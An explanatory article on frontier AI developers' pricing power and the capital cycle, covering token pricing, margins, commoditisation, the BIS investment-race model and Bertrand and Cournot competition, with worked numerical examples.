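# Pricing power and the capital cycle among frontier AI developers

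## What frontier developers sell and what pricing power means

Frontier AI developers are companies whose best large language models are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They spend billions of dollars developing models that produce text, code and other output on request, then charge people and businesses to use them. Pricing power is the ability to hold prices well above the cost of serving one more request without losing so many customers that profit falls. It is unclear how much pricing power these companies have or how long it will last, because several sell models of similar quality and cheaper rivals are close behind.

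### What a customer buys

A language model reads and generates text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The simplest product is metered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to the model and get text back. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of token that sellers meter. Prompt tokens are what the customer sends, and completion tokens are what the model generates in reply. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, the intermediate working before an answer. Cached tokens are parts of a prompt, such as long standing instructions, that the seller has processed once and stored for reuse.

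Prices roughly follow the work the hardware does. A model processes a prompt in a single pass but generates its reply one token at a time, so the reply costs more per token. Across the models that Demirer and colleagues tracked, a reply token cost three times as much as a prompt token at the median. Cached tokens are the cheapest because the machine skips most of the computation for them.

A list price is the posted price per million tokens, before any negotiated discount. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol listed at $5 for input and $30 for output, according to figures collected in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). At those rates, a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents for the prompt and 3 cents for the answer, or 8 cents in total. If the model also generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers,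 and the seller bills them as output, the total rises to 20 cents.

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, listed at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 40 to 50 percent below GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less, because it generated about 130 million output tokens, against a median of 63 million for other models.

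Many customers pay a flat monthly subscription for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a price per token. The fee is the same whether a subscriber sends ten requests or ten thousand, so the developer bears the risk of heavy use. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each bring in about half of its revenue, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has also sold advertising inside ChatGPT since February 2026, and by August that business was on track for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

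The third thing developers sell is a finished product built around a model. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent that works through the many steps of a programming task by itself. Taboga lists what such a product adds to the bare model: a harness (the software that assembles prompts, calls the model repeatedly and handles failures), tools such as a web browser, search over current or private information, the machines that serve it all, and contractual promises about uptime, security and support. A rival whose model scores as well on tests would still have to match these additions.

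### From revenue to profit

Developers pay for research and training before they sell anything, and the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many requests it later answers. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for the computing behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both models from 2023. Each figure covers a single training run, and the research around it costs far more. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for research and development, according to audited accounts that the journalist Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

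Inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, costs money with every use. Then come sales staff, marketing and administration.

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more token, including inference but not training. It depends on the time horizon. A developer that has rented chips under a contract it cannot cancel pays almost nothing extra to serve another token while some of those chips sit idle. Once all the chips are in use, serving another token means renting more chips or turning away another customer. Over a year or two, marginal cost includes the rent on the chips, and this longer horizon is the sensible one for judging whether a price can last.

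Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $3 billion to research and train one model, sells tokens at an average of $10 per million, and pays $4 per million to serve them. Its gross margin is 60 percent. Each million tokens sold leaves $6 towards the cost of research and training, so the developer has to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover that $3 billion. Those sales bring in $5 billion, which covers the $3 billion and another $2 billion for inference but leaves nothing for other expenses, such as sales salaries.

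If customers move on to a newer model after 300 trillion tokens, the developer still has a 60 percent gross margin but has recovered only $1.8 billion of the model's development cost, leaving a $1.2 billion loss. Rapid growth adds to the developer's losses, because it must pay for the next, larger model before it has recovered the cost of the current one.

| Invented case | Price per million tokens | Serving cost per million | Gross margin | Left towards training | Tokens needed to recover $3 billion |
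|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $4 | 60% | $6 | 500 trillion |
| Price and serving cost both halve | $5 | $2 | 60% | $3 | 1,000 trillion |
| Only the price halves | $5 | $4 | 20% | $1 | 3,000 trillion |

A developer can survive falling prices if its serving costs fall as fast. If both halve, it must sell twice as many tokens to cover the same training bill. It must sell six times as many if competition halves the price and serving costs don't change.

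OpenAI's 2025 accounts follow the same pattern as the example. According to Zitron's figures, revenue was $13.07 billion and the cost of that revenue was $7.5 billion, a gross margin of about 43 percent, but the operating loss was $20.92 billion. Anthropic reports revenue as a multiple of its spending on computing. That ratio is not a gross margin because, as the investor-research site Sacra points out, the spending covers more than serving customers.

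### Pricing power and commoditisation

If the invented developer raises its price from $10 to $11, the amount left on each million tokens rises from $6 to $7. It then earns more as long as it loses less than a seventh of its volume, about 14 percent. A developer with pricing power can raise its price this way and keep most of its customers instead of losing them to a rival that still charges $10.

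A high gross margin is weak evidence of pricing power on its own, because a shortage can produce one too. When computing capacity is scarce, every seller can charge more, even those with nothing special to offer. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep developers' margins high. Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that new data centres and more efficient software will end both the shortage and the extra margin it creates. An overall loss doesn't rule out pricing power either, since a developer with plenty of it may still choose to spend so much on research that it loses money.

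Commoditisation happens when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and choose on price, as they do with wheat or copper. Narayanan and Kapur think bare model access is unusually exposed to it. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave much alike, public benchmarks show buyers the similarity, and routing software lets customers redirect requests easily. Taboga puts more weight on what surrounds the model. A business that has connected a coding agent to its systems, set its permissions and built up a history with it would have to redo that work to switch to another supplier.

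The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapur confine the danger to the sale of raw tokens, and they expect developers to escape it by selling products that are harder to replace. Each company's exposure then depends largely on what it sells. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, they note, whereas in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue through its API.

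Prices in late 2025 suggest that commoditisation was far from complete even for raw tokens. Demirer and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many different models. At equal benchmark scores, models that anyone may download and run were about 87 percent cheaper than closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. Yet the downloadable models handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. If buyers had thought the two groups interchangeable, that share should have been much higher. The economists suggest that either the benchmarks miss real differences in quality or buyers value the cheaper models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and thinner support. The gap in usage did not last. Taboga estimates that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US developers carried only 23 percent of OpenRouter's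 traffic.

### The kinds of firm

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone developers. They earn most of their revenue from their models and rent much of their computing capacity from companies that also compete with them. Google and Meta are integrated companies with large advertising businesses and their own data centres. Google can include its Gemini models in office software that a business already pays for, so the AI appears to come at no extra charge. A standalone developer has no older product whose price could cover the cost of its models in this way.

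Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, although the training data and code may stay secret. Prominent examples are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google fall into both categories, because they keep their best models closed but have published the weights of smaller ones.

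Independent hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra download open-weight models, run them on specialised chips and charge by the token. They do not train frontier models.

Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing capacity to developers and hosts. They also resell closed models under contract, generally at the developer's own price. They collect rent whichever model is winning, but their investments give them a stake in which developers succeed. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google's parent company in Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals.

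### Why open models sell near their serving cost

Suppose serving a million tokens of an open model costs $1, including chip rental and an ordinary profit for the host. One host charges $3. A second host downloads the same weights, without needing anyone's permission, and charges $2. Neither has a training bill to recover, so each gains from any sale above $1, and a marketplace such as OpenRouter can send requests to whichever is cheaper. The hosts undercut each other until the price is near $1, where a further cut would lose money. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and on what terms, so competitors can undercut it only with a different model.

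OpenRouter data fit this account fairly well. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts and other inference sellers there in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. By then, at least ten sellers offered each of 14 open models. Weighted by use, a seller's price changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for an open model and 0.9 percent for a closed one, and open-model prices tended to drift down.

Different hosts, however, charged widely different prices for the same open weights, which surprised the economists. Speed explains some of the difference, since hosts that generate text faster charge more. Hosts also have little reason to cut prices when chips are scarce. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

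This competition makes it hard for the open-weight developer to recover training costs from token sales, so it has to look to other products or backers. The open model's price also limits what the closed developer can charge. Customers for whom the open model is good enough can buy access to it for little more than the cost of running it, so the closed developer can charge them a premium only for what they would miss by using the open model.

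### Creating value, capturing it and earning a return

Arguments about an AI boom often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI creates value, whether developers capture that value, and whether their investors earn more than the cost of capital.

If a law firm saves $1,000 of staff time by using a model to review a contract, and the review costs the developer $4 to serve, the model has created $996 of value. Any price between $4 and $1,000 leaves both sides better off, and competition determines the price within that range. At $900 the developer captures $896 of the gain, while at $10 it captures $6 and the law firm or its clients keep the rest. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value but doubt that sellers of raw tokens will keep much of it.

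The cost of capital is the return that investors could expect elsewhere for a similar risk. If investors put $100 billion into a developer that eventually earns a steady $6 billion a year, the company is profitable, but the investors have done badly if they could have earned 10 percent elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of commercial aviation. Cheap flights have served businesses of every kind, but airlines have typically kept net margins of 2 to 4 percent, often too little to cover their cost of capital. Pricing power helps investors only if it outlasts the capacity that they and their competitors pay to build. The theory of the capital cycle gives a reason to doubt that it will, because it holds that high returns attract the investment that later lowers them.

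## Capital-cycle theory and what it predicts for AI developers

The best-known account of the capital cycle comes from Marathon Asset Management, a London fund manager that used the idea to choose shares and explained it in letters to its clients. *Capital Returns* (2016), edited by the financial historian Edward Chancellor, is a selection of the letters from 2002 to 2015, and his introduction sets out the theory. When an industry earns more than its cost of capital, companies expand and new ones enter. The extra capacity takes time to build. Once it is running, competition pushes returns down, often below the cost of capital, and investors stop funding expansion. Companies then close plants, merge or fail until competition weakens enough for returns to rise again.

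Marathon's analysts put more weight on supply than most analysts, who spend their effort forecasting demand. Demand forecasts go wrong easily and tend to be too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones. Supply is easier to forecast because anyone can count the factories under construction.

### From boom to glut

Mining companies went through such a boom after 2000. Chinese demand raised the price of metals, and the miners' return on capital climbed from about 7.5 percent at the turn of the century to nearly 35 percent in 2005. Their annual capital spending, on buildings and equipment, rose from about $30 billion when the boom began to more than $160 billion at its peak. A new iron ore mine takes up to nine years to develop, and much of the ore therefore reached the market long after companies had decided to mine it. Chinese growth slowed from about 2011. By April 2015 the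 price of seaborne iron ore had fallen roughly 70 percent from its peak, and mines that companies had approved when prices were high were due to keep opening for several more years.

The miners were right that China would want far more ore; world production doubled between 2000 and 2011. But they misjudged how much capacity they and their competitors were adding in total. That mistake is easy to make because prices stay high while new mines are under construction, so a company that looks only at the price cannot see that its rivals have already ordered enough new capacity.

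A boom does less lasting damage where builders can't respond to high prices by adding supply. Britain and Australia had house-price bubbles in the 2000s much like America's, but strict building rules held back new supply. Chancellor says this is a large part of why both markets recovered quickly after the financial crisis. In the United States, the excess stock of new homes in 2006 was about five times what newly formed households needed in a year.

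### Why rivals overshoot together

Any one company could avoid the trap by waiting, so the theory must explain why so many expand at once. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, looked for an explanation in dry bulk shipping, which carries cargoes such as ore, coal and grain. Ships have a second-hand market, so an owner's return can be measured as the ship's earnings plus or minus the change in its resale price. They found that when ships were earning a lot, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but returns afterwards were low.

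To account for this, Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model in which shipowners overestimate how long a rise in demand will last and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. Chancellor's figures for the 2000s illustrate the scale. Daily rates for Panamax ships, a common size of bulk carrier, rose tenfold between 2001 and 2007. New ships take up to three years to arrive, and the world's dry bulk fleet doubled between 2004 and 2009, just as the world economy slumped. Rates fell 90 percent. An investor who bought into shipping in the summer of 2007 would have lost two-thirds of the money.

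Executives may also expand knowing the risks. A chief executive's pay often depends on the company's earnings or market value, and the share price often jumps when the company announces a big new plant. Bankers earn fees for raising the money. A company that holds back also risks losing customers to a rival that expands.

Larry Swedroe's Morningstar article *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* presents the fund manager Kai Wu's version of this argument for AI. Wu thinks the large technology companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's safest choice leaves all of them worse off. As a group, they would do best to coordinate and invest moderately, but each fears falling behind. Companies that used to dominate separate markets, such as search, social media and shopping, are also now competing in the same one because of AI.

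### What extra capacity does to returns

A hypothetical industry has capital of 100 and earns revenue of 45 a year. Its annual costs are 20, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its working life. The remaining 25 is a 25 percent return on capital, which attracts another 100 of capital. Capacity, output and costs all double.

This example assumes customers spend the same total on the product whatever its price, so halving the price doubles the quantity they buy (a price elasticity of −1). Growth in demand then means growth in that total. If demand has grown 50 percent by the time the new capacity opens, revenue is 67.5 and costs are 40. The profit of 27.5 is higher than before, but the industry has twice as much capital, so its return is only 13.75 percent.

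| Growth in demand | Change in price | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Return on capital of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 90 | 40 | 50 | 25% |
| 50% | −25% | 67.5 | 40 | 27.5 | 13.75% |
| 20% | −40% | 54 | 40 | 14 | 7% |

If investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere, a 7 percent return is a failure, even though customer spending has risen by a fifth. Demand would have had to grow by a third for the industry to reach 10 percent.

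The expansion also reduces the companies' combined profit. Their customers' total spending doesn't depend on the price, so new capacity adds nothing to revenue. With demand up 50 percent and no expansion, the original 100 of capital would have earned 47.5 a year, whereas the full 200 earns only 27.5. A newcomer would still have reason to supply the second 100, because it would earn 13.75 percent on it at the expense of the companies already there.

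### Warning signs

Capital-cycle investors compare an industry's capital spending with its depreciation. A ratio near 1 means companies are roughly replacing what wears out, and one well above 1 means they are adding capacity. The ratio for the large miners rose from 1.1 in 2001 to 3 in 2012.

Capital-cycle investors also look for new entrants and share issues. Fortescue, a relative newcomer, had become the world's fourth-largest iron ore producer by 2011. Annual share sales by small and mid-sized miners rose from about $1 billion in 2005 to $30 billion by mid-2011, then fell to only about $2 billion by early 2014. MOI Global's *Lessons from 'Capital Returns', the Classic by Marathon* adds that new listings and big mergers tend to cluster near the top of a cycle, and that companies tend to buy back their own shares after a downturn.

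These measures need some adjustment for AI because the ratio of capital spending to depreciation depends on how long the equipment lasts. If a company doubles its capital spending every year and writes off each purchase in equal yearly amounts, the ratio settles at about 5 for equipment that lasts ten years, but only about 2.6 for equipment that lasts five, which is nearer the life of an AI chip. A ratio of 3 would therefore indicate faster expansion in computing than in mining.

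A developer that rents its computing capacity has little capital spending of its own. The nearest equivalent is its compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not it uses it. To measure the whole expansion, an analyst has to include these contracts without counting the same data centre twice, once as the owner's investment and again as the developer's commitment.

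Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), expected AI investment to outgrow the cash that companies generate and to rely increasingly on debt, but judged the risks to financial stability moderate. Frost, Kansal and colleagues, in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026), found that other AI firms supplied 55.2 percent of the investment that AI firms received between 2021 and 2025, by deal value. In 46.4 percent of AI-to-AI investment by value, the investor and the recipient also had a supplier relationship.

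A chip maker may take a stake in one of its customers because it knows that customer better than a bank does, or because it wants to secure a buyer. Frost and colleagues accept reasons of this kind, but such deals weaken two of the usual signals. The customer's success in raising money no longer indicates that outsiders approve of its plans, and the chip maker's sales are no longer independent evidence of demand.

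### Evidence from share returns

Cases such as mining and shipping are a weak test of the theory because an author can choose the ones that fit. Chancellor admits to leaving out letters that proved wrong and jokes that they would fill "a far larger volume". In the CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2016), the investment writer William Bernstein admired the introduction but found many of the letters self-congratulatory.

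Studies of whole stock markets avoid much of this problem. Researchers sort companies by how fast their total assets have grown, then compare shareholders' later returns. In the *Journal of Finance* in 2008, Cooper, Gulen and Schill reported that companies that expand through mergers, share issues or new loans tend to have low returns afterwards, while those that shrink by spinning off divisions, buying back shares or repaying debt early tend to have high ones. The low returns after expansion lasted up to five years. They found that asset growth predicted returns better than company size, recent share-price performance or share price relative to book value. Chancellor cites a 2004 paper by Titman, Wei and Xie on capital investment and stock returns as part of the same evidence.

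In a later study, Wu found that slow growers outperformed fast growers by 8.4 percentage points a year between 1963 and 2025. He found this gap in all ten market sectors, in the United States, Europe and Asia, and both during and outside bubbles. If slow growers returned 10 percent a year and fast growers 1.6 percent, $100 invested for five years would become $161 in slow growers and $108 in fast growers. Wu has an interest in the result because his firm sells two funds based on his findings, but the academic studies point the same way.

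This does not establish that AI developers will lose their pricing power. The gap is an average, and some companies that expand fast do very well. Share returns also depend on the starting price. A company can expand, keep its margins and raise its profits every year, and its shareholders will still do badly if they paid a price based on even faster growth.

Heavy investment can be followed by low returns even if nobody makes a mistake. When investors accept a lower return, capital is cheap and more projects are worth funding, so investment rises and later returns are low. The evidence from shipping, where many owners buy much the same asset, may also apply poorly to AI models, which differ in quality. The studies justify suspicion of fast expansion, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that this one will end badly, because AI is a single industry in the middle of its first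 great boom.

### The BIS model of an investment race

Companies can also over-invest in a market where the winners will have plenty of pricing power. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a model of this in July 2026, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race*. The paper treats the AI boom as a winner-take-most contest, in which a few firms will end up with most of the revenue. In the model, firms invest to win one of the dominant positions without knowing how productive the technology will be. They can borrow, and they can finance one another through shareholdings tied to purchases. Their hardware is specialised, so a firm that has to sell it in a crisis will find few buyers.

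A textbook contest, much cruder than the BIS model, illustrates the incentive. Four firms compete for total revenue of 100, and each receives a share equal to its share of total investment. If each invests 2, each collects 25. A firm that raises its investment to 4 accounts for 40% of the total and collects 40, gaining 15 in revenue for 2 in extra spending. The other three have the same incentive, so spending rises until one more unit of investment brings in only one more unit of revenue, which happens when every firm has invested 18.75. Each firm still collects 25, but total investment has risen from 8 to 75.

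Each firm ignores the revenue that its spending takes from the others. This is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. In the BIS model, investment also produces something useful, so the best amount for society is well above zero, but the contest drives firms past it. Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. The resulting estimate of investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level in a cautious baseline, and about three times when demand is less elastic. A larger excess is plausible in the second case because lower prices win few extra sales, so new capacity does little for society, yet a firm can still use it to take revenue from a competitor.

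Debt makes the end of the race worse. When revenue disappoints, firms that cannot pay their lenders have to sell specialised equipment at the same time, which lowers the equipment's price and weakens other borrowers. In the model, a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and a rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. One firm's failure can also spread to others through the industry's shareholdings and contracts.

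The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* applies the model to two scenarios for capital spending up to 2030. In "AI delivers", firms receive all the revenue they hope for. In "AI disappoints", the technology's productivity is half as high and some financing arrangements fail. The report measures success by the industry's revenue minus its capital spending and debt payments. This figure falls as competition drives spending up, and it can turn negative in adverse scenarios.

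The figure of 1.5 is a model's output, not a measurement of waste. It compares investment with what would be best for society rather than for shareholders. Above all, the figure depends on the contest, and Rungcharoenkitkul raises doubts about the boom only "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions".

The presence of at least three developers at the frontier suggests that several can share the market. If so, firms may gain less from outspending their rivals than they believe, but the belief is enough to drive the spending. Firms that spend heavily to dominate the market and fail will still face ordinary price competition afterwards.

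### Could demand or short-lived chips prevent a glut?

Demand may grow fast enough to fill all the capacity the industry builds. In the worked example, the return depends heavily on how buyers respond to price. With demand growth of 20 percent, the return was 7 percent, assuming that a 1 percent price cut raised sales by about 1 percent. If the same cut raised sales by 2 percent, the price would have to fall only 23 percent to fill the new capacity, and the return would be about 15 percent. If it raised sales by only half a percent, revenue would drop to 32.4 and the industry would make a loss.

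Even Rungcharoenkitkul accepts the case for a large expansion. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes him as calling potential demand for AI services "clearly vast". The mining boom shows that vast demand isn't enough, because it also has to grow faster than all companies' expansion plans combined.

A more speculative, longer-run worry is that automation could shrink the consumer market that rewards AI companies for innovating. In one of several scenarios in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), large-scale automation moves income away from workers, who spend most of it, and towards further investment. In the scenario at the other extreme, AI leads to explosive growth.

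Shortages of electricity and chips might protect returns the way building rules protected British house prices, but only if the shortages last and companies respond by building less. The BIS instead expects firms to sign long contracts to secure future capacity, which would leave them more exposed if demand falls short.

A second objection is that chips age quickly. Railway track and optical fibre lasted for decades after their builders went bankrupt, whereas surplus chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Suppose an industry has capacity of 200, customers want only 120 at the old price, demand grows 5 percent a year and nobody orders more equipment. Suppose also that the same amount of equipment retires each year. The glut takes seven years to clear if equipment lasts 40 years, but only two if it lasts five. A real glut of chips would take somewhat longer to clear, because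 most chips are still new after a boom and few would retire in the first years.

The short life of chips therefore makes a glut briefer but more expensive for their owners. Someone who buys a chip with a useful life of five years and earns almost nothing on it for two of them has lost 40 percent of its working life. A railway's owner could wait for demand to recover because the track lasted much longer. After adjusting for the short life of chips, Wu finds that AI spending is larger relative to the economy than America's railway building was in the 1860s and 1870s. Data-centre buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so any surplus of them would also last longer.

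### Separate predictions for landlords and tenants

Companies in the AI boom occupy different positions in the cycle. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that large cloud companies may have strong finances while specialist data-centre builders struggle to get electricity, and that developers' revenue may grow rapidly while their valuations assume optimistic margins. The most important division for pricing power is between companies that own computing capacity and those that rent it.

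The worked example applies almost directly to owners of data centres, who are in much the same position as shipowners. An hour on a given type of chip is fairly similar wherever it runs, so the rent should fall once capacity exceeds demand.

A developer that rents computing capacity is in the position of a shipowner's customer. It gains from a glut, just as internet companies such as Netflix gained when too much fibre made bandwidth cheap. An excess of data centres therefore does not by itself make developers unprofitable. The hypothetical developer described earlier sells a million tokens for $10 and pays $4 to serve them. If a glut halves its computing costs and it keeps its customers at the old price, its gross margin rises from 60 to 80 percent.

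But its rivals can also rent at the lower price. If they use the saving to attract customers and the price of tokens also halves, the developer's margin returns to 60 percent, but it earns half as much on each token as it did before the rent fell. A developer with a long contract at the old rent has a margin of only 20 percent. Because it owes the rent anyway, it would rather sell tokens at almost any price than leave the chips idle, and doing so pushes the market price down further.

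A shortage of computing can keep AI developers' margins high even without pricing power. If margins stayed high once computing became plentiful, that would be strong evidence of pricing power.

| Who | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of data centres | Capital spending runs far ahead of depreciation and of the cash the business earns, and debt and share issues cover the difference | Owners pay for expansion from their earnings and slow down before demand does |
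| Owners of data centres | As new capacity opens, rents fall faster than the ageing of the chips explains, and return on capital drops | Rents and returns hold up while capacity multiplies |
| Owners of data centres | Low returns lead to cancelled projects, write-downs and mergers, after which rents recover | Companies keep building for years despite poor returns |
| Developers who rent | High returns and easy funding bring new competitors close to the frontier, and the price of a fixed level of capability falls faster than the cost of serving it | Few rivals come close, or prices fall no faster than costs |
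| Developers who rent | Gross margins narrow once computing is plentiful, most of all for sellers of raw tokens | Margins hold or widen during a glut |
| Developers who rent | Those with long, fixed compute commitments suffer more than those who can renegotiate or leave | Contract terms make little difference to profits |

The theory predicts direction much better than timing. Marathon's founders describe when their approach will pay off as highly uncertain, which is why they held many shares for long periods. A year or two of high margins would therefore not refute the predictions for developers, especially if computing remained scarce throughout.

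The winner-take-most race in the BIS model would end differently from an ordinary capital cycle. In an ordinary cycle, the survivors recover because capacity has shrunk, then lose their high returns when the next wave of investment arrives. In a winner-take-most race, a few developers would win large market shares and might keep high margins for a long time, even if the industry as a whole had wasted a lot of money. Telling the two apart requires examining how developers compete on price and what lets one charge more than another that pays the same rent.

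## Economic models of price competition between developers

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a market in which sellers of identical goods set their prices and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose two developers can each serve a million tokens for $4 and both charge $10. Either can take all the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they keep cutting until the price reaches $4. The hosts of open models behave much like this, undercutting each other until the price nears their serving cost.

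Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate profit. For developers the result is worse than zero profit, since at $4 neither recovers any of its training costs. A developer that foresaw this would not enter the market, which would leave the other with a monopoly. Bertrand's model therefore can't describe an industry for long when several sellers keep paying large development bills, because some of them will stop spending unless prices stay above marginal cost.

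### Does inference meet Bertrand's conditions?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference meets the conditions for price competition unusually well: developers have similar models and similar costs, none has a local monopoly, prices can change freely, and customers can switch easily. Their argument concerns the long run, once expensive training runs no longer produce much better models, but each condition can be tested in the present market.

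Price competition depends most on how similar the models are. Public benchmarks make that similarity visible, whereas Apple avoids such comparisons by advertising the experience of using its products instead of processor speeds. But buyers do respond to the differences that remain. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) matched weekly sales on OpenRouter with benchmark results. It estimated that a gain of one standard deviation in capability, which is a large gap, multiplies a model's share about fifteen times if its price and other measured features stay the same. That implies even a tenth of the gap adds about 30 percent to sales. Buyers this sensitive to capability will also leave a developer as soon as a rival moves ahead.

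Developers' costs differ more than Narayanan and Kapur suggest. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers and attributed it to model design, not cheaper computing. Training costs affect who can afford to compete, but the lowest price at which a finished model is worth selling depends on the cost of inference, which varies with the hardware. In *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) reported that Nvidia's GB300 chips generated about 17 times as many tokens per second as the older H100 and cost about 70 percent more to own and run, so each token cost about a tenth as much. If a rival with the older chips spent $4 to serve a given number of tokens, a developer with the new chips could serve them for about 40 cents, charge just under $4 and take the whole market until the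 rival got the same chips.

The assumption that there are no local monopolies is easier to accept. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway could charge more in a town that no other line reached. The main obstacle to competition is capacity, because a developer whose chips are all in use can't take a rival's customers, however low its price.

Developers can change their prices but rarely do. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of closed models changed in only 4.8 percent of the months the models were on sale. Developers compete on price mainly when they release new models. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a third of the price of the previous Opus model. This competition is slower than the undercutting in Bertrand's theory, but buyers still get more for their money.

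Sellers in Bertrand's model also set prices only once, whereas developers watch each other's posted prices for years and can match any cut. Suppose two developers share a profit of 100 a month at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it collects nearly 100 for a month and nothing afterwards, instead of 50 every month. Patient developers could therefore keep prices high without discussing them. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly unlikely because models just behind the frontier compete so fiercely. Rapid progress also weakens the incentive to keep prices high, since a developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months has little future profit to protect.

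An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing one line of code, yet Zhang and colleagues estimated that usage took about five and a half weeks to move halfway to its new level after a change in the available models. Buyers first have to test a new model on their own work. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly, and products built around the models can slow them further.

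If prices fell close to cost, the industry could not easily make up for it with extra volume. Narayanan and Kapur assume a net margin of 5 percent and an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion to recover over five years, which would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. This overstates the revenue needed, because net profit is calculated after depreciation, so customers have already paid for much of the equipment. A 10 percent annual return on the investment would require half as much revenue, $8 trillion to $16 trillion a year, which is still about 6 to 13 percent of the world's economic output.

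### When models differ

When buyers see differences between models, a developer can raise its price without losing everyone. Zhang and colleagues derive the margin that earns such a developer the most:

(p − MC) / p = 1 / (λ(1 − S) + ε)

- p is the price of a token and MC is its marginal cost, so the left side is the gross margin.
- λ (lambda) measures how strongly price affects buyers' choice between models. It is high when they see the models as interchangeable.
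- S is the developer's share of the market, counting all its models together.
- ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which customers who stay reduce their use when the price rises by 1 percent.

If a developer raises all its prices by 1 percent, it loses about λ(1 − S) percent of its customers to other suppliers. The factor (1 − S) is included because a developer with a large share, S, has fewer customers to lose to them. Those who stay use ε percent less, so total sales fall by λ(1 − S) + ε percent. The formula gives the margin at which the extra revenue from the remaining sales equals the profit from the lost sales.

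Suppose a developer has 30 percent of the market (S = 0.3), its remaining customers don't reduce their use (ε = 0), and it pays $4 to serve a million tokens. The last column uses the earlier example of a model that cost $3 billion to develop.

| λ | Margin | Price per million tokens | Tokens needed to recover $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | $7.64 | 825 trillion |
| 10 | 14% | $4.67 | 4,500 trillion |
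| 100 | 1.4% | $4.06 | about 52,000 trillion |

As λ grows, the margin approaches zero, as in Bertrand's model. Commoditisation is, in effect, a rise in λ. Zhang and colleagues estimate λ at between 0.69 and about 2, and the lowest estimate would imply that developers could earn more by raising prices.

The formula assumes that a developer sets each model's price once, at launch, when buyers are still choosing. It gives the profit per token, not the model's total profit. Rivals on OpenRouter mostly hurt an existing model by releasing better models rather than by cutting prices, so a developer can keep the same margin on each token while losing customers.

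### When capacity is limited

In Bertrand's model, each seller can serve every customer. In the earlier model he was criticising, published by Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, firms choose quantities instead of prices, and the price stays above cost. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) showed that firms competing on price can reach Cournot's result if they have to build capacity first. In this later model, two identical firms choose their capacity, see what the other has built and then set their prices.

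Suppose two firms sell to customers who will pay $16 per million tokens, minus $1 for every trillion tokens sold per day, and capacity costs $4 per million tokens. In this simple case Cournot's price is (a + 2b)/3, where a is the highest price anyone would pay and b is the cost, which gives (16 + 8)/3, or $8. Each firm builds enough capacity to serve 4 trillion tokens a day and earns a 50 percent margin. Neither gains by undercutting the other, because both already sell all they can serve. If one firm alone built enough for 5 trillion, the price would drop to $7 and that firm's daily profit would fall from $16 million to $15 million. Without capacity limits, the two firms would compete the price down to $4.

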